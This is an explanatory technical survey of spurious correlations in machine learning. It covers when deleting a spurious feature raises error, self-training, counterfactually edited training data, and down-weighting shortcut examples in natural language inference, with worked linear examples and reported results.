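IRM's penalty probably damaged useful features in the film-review classifier along with the spurious one. Deleting a spurious feature from the input avoids this damage, but accuracy can still fall, because training may then select a different model from the many that fit the training data equally well. Khani and Liang work out when this change in model raises the error.

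Khani and Liang's explanation concerns models with more weights than training examples. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero then converges to the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among the solutions that fit the training set perfectly. They compare two such solutions, a *core model* that receives only the core features and a *full model* that also receives the spurious feature.

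### A model with one training example

Their smallest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is its hidden weight on z₂. Since z₁ and z₂ determine s, it adds no information beyond them. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives s = 1 and y = 2.

To fit this example, the core model must give z₁ a weight of 2. The example reveals nothing about z₂, so the minimum-norm solution gives z₂ a weight of 0, and the sum of squared weights is 4. The full model can split the work between z₁ and s. It gives each a weight of 1, which fits the example equally well with a sum of only 2. Replacing s with its definition turns the full model's prediction into

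z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂.

Both models now weight z₁ correctly, but the full model also puts an implicit weight of α on z₂, whose correct weight is 2. On a new example, the core model is off by 2 times the size of z₂, and the full model by |α − 2| times the size of z₂. The full model is therefore better whenever α is between 0 and 4, and it has no error when α is 2. If α is −2, its error is twice the core model's. Because the training example gave no information about z₂, the full model does better only when the spurious feature happens to depend on z₂ in much the same way as the target does.

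With a third core feature, deleting s can help on some examples and hurt on others. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, with the training example again varying only in z₁. The full model's implicit weights are 2, 2 and −2, so its weight on z₂ is correct and its weight on z₃ is off by 4. The core model's weights on z₂ and z₃ are each off by 2. Deleting s therefore raises the error for a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and lowers it for a group whose members differ mainly in z₃.

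### When deletion raises the error

Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 generalizes these examples. The full model learns how much weight to give s using only the directions in which the training data vary. At test time, that weight also affects predictions in directions the training data never covered. Deleting s raises the error when the learned weight suits those unseen directions better than a weight of zero.

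To state this precisely, let θ be the true weights of the target and β the weights that determine s. Let Π project onto the directions seen in training, so that I − Π projects onto the unseen ones, and let Σ be the matrix that describes how the core features vary in the test group. The full model gives s the weight

w = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ).

For the unseen directions, define

A = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ and B = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β.

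A measures how far the target and the spurious feature vary together there, and B measures how much the spurious feature varies. The full model has the lower error exactly when

w and A have the same sign, and |w| < |2A/B|.

The best weight on s for the test group is A/B, so the condition means that w is closer to A/B than zero is. In the two-feature example, w is 1 and 2A/B is 4/α, so the condition holds when α is between 0 and 4.

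A developer cannot check this condition from s and y alone, because it also depends on the core features. A common precaution is to balance the data so that the spurious feature and the label are independent, for example by collecting equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments for each identity term. Khani and Liang prove that this balance does not determine whether deletion raises or lowers the error. For almost any list of values of s and y, they can construct core features that produce either result, even if the test set repeats exactly the same values of s and y.

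In their example, y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The training examples are (1, 0, 0, 0), with y = 1, and (0, 1, 0, 0), with y = 0. Both have s = 1, so s doesn't help predict y. The full model still gives s a weight of 1/3, because this lets it fit the data with smaller weights overall. On the test examples (0, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 1), s and y have the same values as in training. The full model predicts −1/3 for both and the core model predicts 0, so removing s cuts the total squared error from 17/9 to 1. The pair (0, 0, 1, −2) and (0, 1, 0, 0) also has the same s and y values, but the full model predicts 1/3 and 0. The core model again predicts 0, so removing s raises the error from 4/9 to 1.

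### Lipstick, digits and toxic comments

Khani and Liang then tested deletion on two image tasks and one text task, using small neural networks for the image tasks and averaging over 50 runs. In one image task, the network had to predict whether a person wears lipstick in photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity images with 40 labelled attributes. The spurious feature was whether the person wears earrings. People with earrings are almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not to, and people without earrings are almost twice as likely not to wear it as to wear it. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, the network received the earrings feature as a single yes-or-no value next to the pixels. Deletion removed that value but left any earrings visible in the photograph.

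With 1,000 labelled photographs for training, the accuracies were:

| Group | Share of people | Full model | Core model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | −1.0 |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | −3.4 |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | −10.9 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | +5.6 |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | +25.8 |

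The one-point drop is the net result of much larger changes that mostly cancel. Losses in the two groups that follow the usual pattern lower overall accuracy by about 3.5 points, and gains in the other two groups raise it by about 2.5. On these figures, if the mix within each pair of groups stayed the same, deletion would raise overall accuracy when more than about 40% of people went against the pattern, compared with 32% in the dataset.

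Khani and Liang also measured *robust accuracy*, which counts a photograph as correct only if the model is right whichever earrings value it receives. By this measure, the full model's accuracy fell to 66.7%, while the core model's stayed at 82.5% because it never uses that value. They prove that in the linear setting the core model always has higher robust accuracy. Deleting a feature therefore protects against changes in that feature, even where it lowers ordinary accuracy.

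In Double-MNIST, two handwritten digits appear side by side, and the task is to classify the left one. The right digit belongs to the same class 90% of the time. The full model receives both images and the label of the right digit, while the other model receives only the images. Although the left image alone determines the answer, removing the label lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% when the digits matched and rose from 53.4% to 64.1% when they didn't.

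For the text task, Khani and Liang used about 11,000 Wikipedia comments that contain at least one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Chinese". They trained a simple classifier on 500 labelled comments to detect toxic ones, and for the core model they replaced each identity term with a placeholder. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but accuracy varied less between terms. The gap between the terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 20.5 points to 1.8 among non-toxic comments, and from 70.1 to 28.4 among toxic ones.

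Accuracy changed most on comments with the word "gay", rising by 19 points on the non-toxic ones and falling by 40 points on the toxic ones. The core model wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed many more abusive ones. Unlike in the linear examples, part of this loss occurs because the placeholder removes information the classifier needs, since some comments are toxic about one group and harmless about another. Khani and Liang also found biased labels, such as a toxic label on "username is gay". A model that ignores the term can lose measured accuracy by disagreeing with such labels.

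More recent work on text shows a similar trade-off. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) swapped identity terms for other identity terms, instead of removing them, in the training posts for a pretrained Dutch language model. In one version, which drew replacements from hand-made lists, overall accuracy rose from 75% to 79%. The model recognized 84% of acceptable posts, up from 72%, but only 80% of offensive posts, down from 91%. This limits Khani and Liang's finding, because the model became less dependent on identity terms without losing overall accuracy. However, the swaps turned 2,649 posts into 20,393, and the extra examples may explain part of the gain.

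Identity also changes the right answer to some questions put to language models. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 16,000 questions, half of which require a model to treat groups differently. In one, the model must say which headwear a shop with a no-headwear rule may forbid at a job interview. US law protects a hijab but not a baseball cap. Tests of ten models showed that existing methods for reducing bias can make a model worse at recognizing such differences.

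### When other spurious features remain

Deleting one spurious feature can make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang's example has three core features, z₁, z₂ and z₃, each with a true weight of 2, and two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so y = 2 and both spurious features equal 1. The minimum-norm model gives z₁, s₁ and s₂ a weight of 2/3 each. Without s₂, it gives z₁ and s₁ a weight of 1 each.

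| Spurious features available | Weight on s₁ | Implicit weight on z₁ | Implicit weight on z₂ | Implicit weight on z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ and s₂ | 2/3 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Only s₁ | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| True weights | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Deleting s₂ reduces the error on z₃ from 4 to 2 but increases the error on z₂ from 4 to 5, so a group for which s₁ was already a poor predictor becomes worse off. This happens when the two spurious features are positively related in the training data, because each can then partly substitute for the other.

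Khani and Liang looked for this effect in CelebA by giving the network hair colour as a second spurious feature and then deleting it. Overall accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.5%, and robust accuracy against changes in the earrings value fell from 68.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick, the group for which the earrings value misleads the network most, fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. These drops are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small compared with the effect of deleting the earrings value itself.

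A group can also lose accuracy when the model relies no more on the remaining features than it did before. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses classifiers in which each feature counts towards a class with a fixed strength. Suppose the object in a photograph has a strength of 1, and the background and a watermark have strengths of 2 each. If the background is helpful and the watermark misleading, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the classifier is right. Without the background, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier is wrong because nothing cancels out the watermark, whose strength has not changed. If both features are misleading, removing the background raises the total from −3 to −1, which is still wrong but closer to right. Alavi proves that, in this linear model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as training neutralizes more shortcuts, although accuracy on other groups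 can.

Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark added to some images. He trained on images edited so that a feature no longer matched the label, rather than deleting the feature.

| Neutralized in training | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
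| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

The losses were much larger when a network had to tell cats from dogs in a task with eight planted shortcuts. Neutralizing four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the other shortcuts pointed to the wrong animal.

Other kinds of robustness training can have this side effect. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) found that image classifiers trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image relied more on backgrounds than ordinary classifiers did.

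Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, report side effects from reducing bias in language models. They applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, targeting gender, race, religion or profession. Their score rewards a model for preferring coherent sentences and for choosing stereotypical and anti-stereotypical ones equally often. The score improved significantly for the targeted category in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly for other categories in 31.5% of checks. Some of these declines may reflect a loss of coherence rather than greater reliance on another stereotype. None of the four methods deletes a feature from the input, so the result supports the practical warning about side effects more than it supports Khani and Liang's explanation of them.

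### Self-training on unlabelled data

Khani and Liang's remedy keeps the full model's predictions while removing its direct dependence on the spurious feature. A developer trains the full model on the labelled examples and uses it to label a large set of unlabelled ones. The developer then trains a new model on both sets without giving it the spurious feature. In the linear setting, with enough unlabelled examples, the new model makes the same predictions as the full model. In the two-feature example, it would learn the weights 2 and α for z₁ and z₂ directly.

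The experiments used up to 50,000 unlabelled examples:

| Dataset and group | Full model | Core model | Self-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, everyone | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| CelebA, only earrings | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| CelebA, both | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Double-MNIST, all pairs | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Double-MNIST, different digits | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| Toxic comments | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

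On CelebA, self-training recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept nearly all of the gain for people who wear only earrings. This is better than the theory predicts, since a perfect copy of the full model would repeat its mistakes on that group. On Double-MNIST, self-training restored the overall accuracy but lost most of the gain on pairs with different digits. The new model never receives the right digit's label, so changing that label does not affect its predictions, but they can still depend on the right digit because the image still shows it.

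Self-training worked least well on the toxic comments, where it recovered only about half of a 1.1-point loss. The rest of a comment does not always reveal which group its author meant. The full model can use the identity term to label the unlabelled comments correctly, but a model given only the placeholder cannot always reproduce those labels. Unlabelled data can teach a model to infer a missing feature only if the remaining features determine it.

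### More data and pretrained models

The gap between the core and full models on Double-MNIST shrank as the training set grew, for both matching and non-matching digit pairs. This fits the theory, because more varied data leave fewer unseen directions in which the models can differ.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show that with many more examples than features, ordinary linear regression learns almost no dependence on a spurious feature if the core features determine the target up to random noise. Developers often add a penalty on large weights because it lowers the error on new data from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data, the penalty that minimizes this error leaves the model partly dependent on the spurious feature. They also show that a simple type of network with far more weights than examples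 behaves as if it had such a penalty, even when the developer adds none. This built-in penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the size of the input, but making the network larger does not remove it.

Large pretrained models have already been trained on very varied data, so deletion may reduce their accuracy less through this mechanism. But developers still fine-tune them on datasets that are small compared with their number of weights, so the benefit depends on whether pretraining has supplied the task's core features. Alavi's experiments suggest that pretraining can supply these features. In a pretrained network, retraining only the last layer raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. In the cat-and-dog network with four shortcuts, which had no pretraining, the same shortcut-removal method reached 19.0%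 when it retrained only the last layer and 71.3% when it retrained the whole network. Pretraining did not prevent the unequal effects across groups, however, since the Waterbirds losses of 3.8 and 5.7 points occurred in pretrained networks.

In Khani and Liang's linear model, the core features determine the spurious feature, so enough data can make up for removing it. But more pretraining cannot replace information that only the removed feature supplies, such as a fact that only the user knows.

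## Training on minimally edited reviews and sentence pairs

To delete a spurious feature from the input, a developer has to know which feature is spurious. *Counterfactually augmented data* avoids this requirement. People edit a text as little as possible to change its correct label, and the model trains on both versions. The editors only need to know what makes a label apply. Anything they leave unchanged appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts either label.

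Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowdworkers to make minimal edits to film reviews and sentence pairs that would change their labels. One review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. A worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. Other edits were subtler. One worker changed "is fantastic", said of a film's setting, to "is supposed to be fantastic", and another put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm.

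### Flipping the label or keeping it

These edits change a core feature and the label together, whereas another kind of augmentation changes a spurious feature and keeps the label. For example, earlier researchers paired a sentence about a doctor who "ran because he is late" with the same sentence about a woman, so that a model would treat the two alike. Bauer and colleagues similarly swapped identity terms in Dutch posts.

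Joshi and He (2021) point out in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that label-preserving changes keep a model from being too sensitive to its input, while label-flipping changes keep it from being too insensitive. A model that gives every input the same label is perfectly consistent on label-preserving pairs, but it gets at least one text wrong in every label-flipping pair.

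Consistency training on prompt cues is label-preserving, because the training target stays the same whichever option the cue names. A label-flipping pair would instead keep a cue for option B and edit the question, for instance by changing a number so that B becomes correct. Because the cue is the same in both versions, the model could answer both correctly only by using the question.

### Accuracy on original and edited reviews

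Kaushik and colleagues collected edited versions of 2,440 reviews from IMDb, a film website, and used 1,707 of the resulting pairs of original and edited reviews for training. An edit took about five minutes. The table shows results for a linear classifier that uses word frequencies and for BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
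|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both of these sets | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| About 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| About 19,000 original and 1,707 edited | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. It had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Editors did not change such words, so the words no longer predicted the label once both versions were in the training set.

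The fairest comparison is between the third and fourth rows, which use the same number of reviews. Replacing half of the original reviews with edited ones lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points for the linear classifier and 1.7 points for BERT, but raised accuracy on edited reviews by 33.0 and 9.0 points. Adding the edits to 19,000 original reviews did not lower either model's accuracy.

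BERT could also tell edited reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time, so some of the gain on edited reviews may come from learning how the editors write. Results on unedited texts are therefore more convincing. When half of its training reviews were edited, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Joshi and He also cite a follow-up by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, which found that noise hurt performance more when added to the passages that editors had changed than when added elsewhere. This suggests that the editors had located core features.

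The loss of accuracy on ordinary examples was larger for natural language inference. Kaushik and colleagues took sentence pairs from SNLI, a large collection based on photo captions, and asked workers to edit either the first sentence (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis). They then compared BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs with BERT trained on 8,300 pairs of which about four fifths were edited. Training on the mostly edited set lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 73.5% on ordinary pairs but raised it from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with an edited premise and from 66.1% to 69.6% on pairs with an edited hypothesis.

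The edits also weakened a known shortcut. A network that receives only the hypothesis should be unable to do this task, but some words in the hypothesis predict the label. Such a network reached 60.2% accuracy after training on ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the mixture.

### A comparison with the same amount of ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, repeated the sentence-pair experiment with RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained model than BERT. They tested it on MNLI, which poses the same task with text from ten varied sources. Training on the 8,300 pairs that included edits gave no higher median accuracy than training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, though it did better than training on the 1,700 original pairs alone.

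Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits helped mainly by adding variety, but added less than new examples would have. The set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. If editing a pair takes a worker as long as writing a new one, a developer has no obvious reason to pay for edits.

RoBERTa did worse on one test after training with the edits than after training on the 1,700 original pairs alone. The test appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation word without changing the meaning.

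The choice of pretrained model may partly explain why these results are less favourable than the original ones. When Joshi and He trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on MNLI, accuracy was 60.2% with edits and 59.7% with the same number of ordinary pairs. For RoBERTa, the figures were 70.0% and 73.8%. A model with better pretraining can apparently learn more core features from ordinary examples, so it benefits less from the edits.

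### Why partial edits can hurt

Joshi and He use a small linear model to show how edits can remove useful signal. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core features have mean yμ_r and the spurious features have mean yμ_s, where μ_r and μ_s are vectors of length 1. Each feature has independent noise with variance 1.

With unlimited ordinary data, least-squares regression gives the weights

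(μ_r/3, μ_s/3),

so it relies on both kinds of feature equally. The best model that ignores the spurious features has the weights (μ_r/2, 0).

An ideal edit changes the label from y to −y and shifts the core features by −2yμ_r, from one class mean to the other, but leaves the spurious features unchanged. In the combined data, each label therefore occurs equally often with spurious features centred on +μ_s and on −μ_s. Regression then gives the spurious features zero weight and recovers the invariant model, without anyone having to identify those features.

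Now divide the core features into two groups with means yμ₁ and yμ₂, and suppose that editors change only the first group. The second group stays put when the label flips, exactly as the spurious features do, so regression gives it a weight of zero as well. Write a for the squared length of μ₁, which is the share of the core signal that the edits cover. The weights become

(μ₁/(1+a), 0, 0).

Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the invariant model's output, on test data where the spurious features carry no information about the label. The errors are

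1/6 for ordinary training, and (1−a) / (2(1+a)) for training with partial edits.

Partial edits are therefore worse than none when a is below 1/2. (Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but their proof omits the correlation between the edited and unedited core features, which both depend on the label.)

The same assumptions determine how often each model predicts the right label:

| Training | Same relation as in training | Spurious features uninformative | Spurious relation reversed |
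|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Edits to all core features | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Edits to 80% of the core signal | 81.4% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Edits to 50% of the core signal | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Edits to 20% of the core signal | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.3% |

Even complete edits lower in-distribution accuracy by 8 points, because the spurious features were informative there. When the edits change only a fifth of the core signal, accuracy falls another 17 points in every column, with no gain in robustness. The model still beats ordinary training if the spurious relation reverses completely.

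### Training on one type of edit

Real edits are often partial in this sense. Suppose a premise describes a woman with two children who are eating pizza, and an editor makes the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on many such edits may learn to compare verbs and then fail to recognize that a hypothesis mentioning three children is false.

Joshi and He tested this by sorting the SNLI edits into types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on each type in turn. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

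| Type of edit in the test | Ordinary pairs | Trained on word replacements | Trained on insertions | Trained on phrase replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 75.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 77.1% |
| Insertion | 74.9% | 68.6% | 79.3% | 76.4% |
| Phrase replacement | 76.8% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 75.3% |
| Number or quantity | 74.4% | 69.9% | 66.3% | 71.3% |
| Negation | 69.3% | 66.0% | 55.0% | 66.8% |
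| Deletion | 65.8% | 61.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

Training on word replacements raised accuracy on them by 4.5 points and lowered it on all five other types of edit. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points, though that test had only 80 examples. Training on phrase replacements, a broader category that overlaps with the others, transferred better.

The damage was smaller when edited examples made up less of the training data. Joshi and He replaced some ordinary examples in a set of 9,427 yes-or-no questions with 683 edited ones. Training on word replacements then improved accuracy on every type of edit, while training on negation edits lowered accuracy on word and phrase replacements by two to three points. In another experiment, a model trained on 7,000 sentence pairs, 10% of them edited by insertion, scored 77.3% on negation edits, the same as the baseline. The ordinary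 pairs presumably kept the unedited core features useful for prediction.

Edits can also strengthen a spurious correlation. Among pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, contradictions were even more common in the edited data than in the original SNLI pairs. Training with the edits lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 49.6% on the "and false is not true" test and from 63.3% to 55.7% on MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. The edits also strengthened the link between shared vocabulary and entailment.

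### Dropping a weak feature without learning a strong one

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, studied what a model learns in place of a shortcut. They used sequences of ten numbers. Each sequence's label depended only on a "strong" feature, such as whether the first number equals the last. A "weak" feature, the presence of the number 2, was easier to detect. In the initial 200,000 training sequences, either both features were present or neither was, so a network could predict the label from the 2 alone.

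The researchers then added two kinds of counterexample. Weak-only sequences contained a 2 but not the strong feature and were labeled 0. Strong-only sequences contained the strong feature but no 2 and were labeled 1. They trained 1,191 small networks, varying how many of each kind they added and which of four strong features they used.

Adding weak-only counterexamples improved accuracy on weak-only test sequences (regression coefficient 0.37) but had no statistically significant effect on accuracy on strong-only test sequences (0.03). On average, the networks stopped treating a 2 as evidence for the label 1 but became no better at recognizing the strong feature on its own.

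The result depended on how hard the strong feature was to detect. When it was the presence of the number 1, networks learned the right rule even if weak-only counterexamples were extremely rare. When it was a pair of identical neighbouring numbers anywhere in the sequence, networks could stop using the weak feature and still fail to use the strong one. They appeared to learn the strong feature only with many strong-only examples, which are often harder to collect. In natural language inference, for instance, a template can easily produce two sentences that share most of their words without one following from the other, but a person probably has to write a pair in which one follows from the other without shared words.

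Adding a small number of counterexamples could also reduce accuracy on some sequences. As the number of strong-only sequences increased to about 2,000, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on sequences with the strong feature but stagnated or fell on those without it. The networks seemed to have changed their default answer for sequences without a 2, which would mean they still relied on the weak feature. With more counterexamples, accuracy rose on all kinds of sequence.

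Jha and colleagues warn that testing only the targeted weakness can overstate the benefit of augmentation. Their networks were small and had no pretraining, whereas a language model can already answer many questions without a cue. But a prompt with a wrong cue resembles a weak-only counterexample, and better accuracy on such prompts is likewise not evidence that the model answers the underlying questions better.

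### More varied edits from language models

More varied edits help to some extent. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 sentence pairs while adding one type of edit after another, and accuracy on MNLI rose. Language models can cheaply produce more varied edits, but these have had mixed results.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used GPT-2 to rewrite sentences from film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The model had to keep the main concepts but could change much of the rest. Training on these looser rewrites raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.4% to 92.2%, slightly above the 92.0% from human edits. On tweets, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.8%, but human edits reached 81.3%. Adding more rewrites kept raising accuracy on edited film reviews, while accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off. Dropping the requirement to keep the main concepts lowered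 accuracy on almost every test.

Variety also helps when augmentation preserves labels. *Diversity-oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a language model to produce more diverse paraphrases, which improved the classifiers trained on them.

Varied label-flipping edits are of little use if they don't change the label. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, edit texts in six languages. On English sentence pairs, the edits changed a classifier's prediction only 43% to 51% of the time. The models often just inserted "not", much as crowdworkers had. Training on original and edited pairs in all six languages raised accuracy on English pairs from 72.2% to 73.5–74.6%, but lowered it on Swahili pairs from 59.0% to 55.2–57.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak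 results partly to edits that left the true label unchanged, so the classifier was trained on wrong labels.

Training on edited examples works better when the edits are checked. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) trained a classifier on validated edits to judge the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 88.4% on ordinary test data and from 62.8% to 74.6% on edited test pairs. With edits from a prompted model without the full procedure, accuracy on the edited pairs reached only 68.7%. Most work of this kind trains fairly small models, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models has received little attention.

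Román Jaimes (2025) addressed the strengthened correlations directly in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. He first searched SNLI for phrases that predict a label, such as "nobody is", which always appeared with the label "contradiction". GPT-5-mini then edited only the premise, so that each phrase appeared with two different labels. He kept an edit only if two language-model judges both approved it.

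Román Jaimes measured how often a small classifier got both versions of a pair right. Training on the original and edited pairs raised this share from 63.5% to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. When he mixed in an equal number of ordinary pairs, resampled each epoch, the share stayed at 81.0% and ordinary accuracy recovered to 88.4%. But the test edits came from the same procedure as the training edits, so the gain may not extend to core features that the procedure rarely changes. More varied and better-checked edits have reduced but not eliminated the problem that Joshi and He identified.

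## Down-weighting shortcut examples in natural language inference

A developer can reduce the influence of training examples that a shortcut solves, without editing the data. Researchers developed this approach largely on natural language inference. Unlike IRM, it needs no separate environments, but the developer must identify the shortcut in advance.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that shortcuts cause many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks. In one example, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia using that hospital's pneumonia rate.

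### The word-overlap shortcut

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by checking that the premise contains the hypothesis's words. But the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" also contains those words, and it does not entail the hypothesis.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS from 30,000 such pairs. In half of them, the premise entails the hypothesis. HANS covers three versions of the shortcut. A model may predict entailment when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, when it repeats an unbroken run of them (wrongly inferring "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced"), or when it repeats a complete grammatical unit (wrongly inferring "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran").

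In the MNLI training set, 2,158 pairs support the first version of the shortcut and 261 contradict it, so it is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. About half of the contradicting pairs have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could treat those as a simple exception.

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, and all four labelled nearly every HANS pair as entailment. BERT scored 84% on MNLI but 0% on HANS pairs where the hypothesis swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The models scored below 10% on most kinds of non-entailed pair. Half of the pairs are entailed, so a model that always follows the shortcut scores 50% overall. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so the shortcut is unlikely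 to explain their errors.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data fixed most of the errors, but not always by teaching the right rule. When McCoy and colleagues included non-entailed pairs with passive premises but left out the entailed ones, BERT's accuracy on the entailed ones was 0%. It had probably learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

### Two ways to reduce an example's influence

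Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train a deliberately *biased model*. For HANS, this is a simple classifier that receives only measures of word overlap. If it gives a training example's correct label a high probability, the shortcut solves that example. They then train the main model with an adjusted loss and discard the biased model before testing.

Write p_k and b_k for the probabilities that the main model and the biased model give to label k, and y for the correct label. Ordinary training minimizes −log p_y. *Reweighting* multiplies this loss by the probability that the biased model gives to the wrong labels:

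−(1 − b_y) log p_y.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, use a stronger version that squares the factor 1 − b_y. The other method, *product of experts*, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the products so that they sum to 1, and applies the usual loss to the result:

−log [ p_y b_y / Σ_k p_k b_k ].

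Suppose the main model gives entailment a probability of 0.5, and neutral and contradiction 0.25 each. The hypothesis repeats the premise's words, so the biased model gives entailment 0.9 and the other labels 0.05 each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.45 for entailment and 0.0125 for each other label. After rescaling so that the three values sum to 1, entailment has a probability of 0.947. The example is therefore easy if the correct label is entailment and hard if it is neutral. For both cases, the table gives the loss and the "push", meaning how strongly the loss raises the main model's score for the correct label.

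| Training | Loss, easy example | Push, easy example | Loss, hard example | Push, hard example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| Reweighting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 0.71 |
| Product of experts | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.64 | 0.97 |

Both methods cut the easy example's influence on training to about a tenth. Product of experts also increases the hard example's influence, because the main model has to overcome the biased model's error.

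*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) shows that, with the product, the main model learns nothing from an example when the biased model is certain and right, and trains as usual when the biased model gives every label the same probability. With a biased model built on hand-made features, deleting the examples it gets right lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 51.7%, while the product lowered it to 81.7%.

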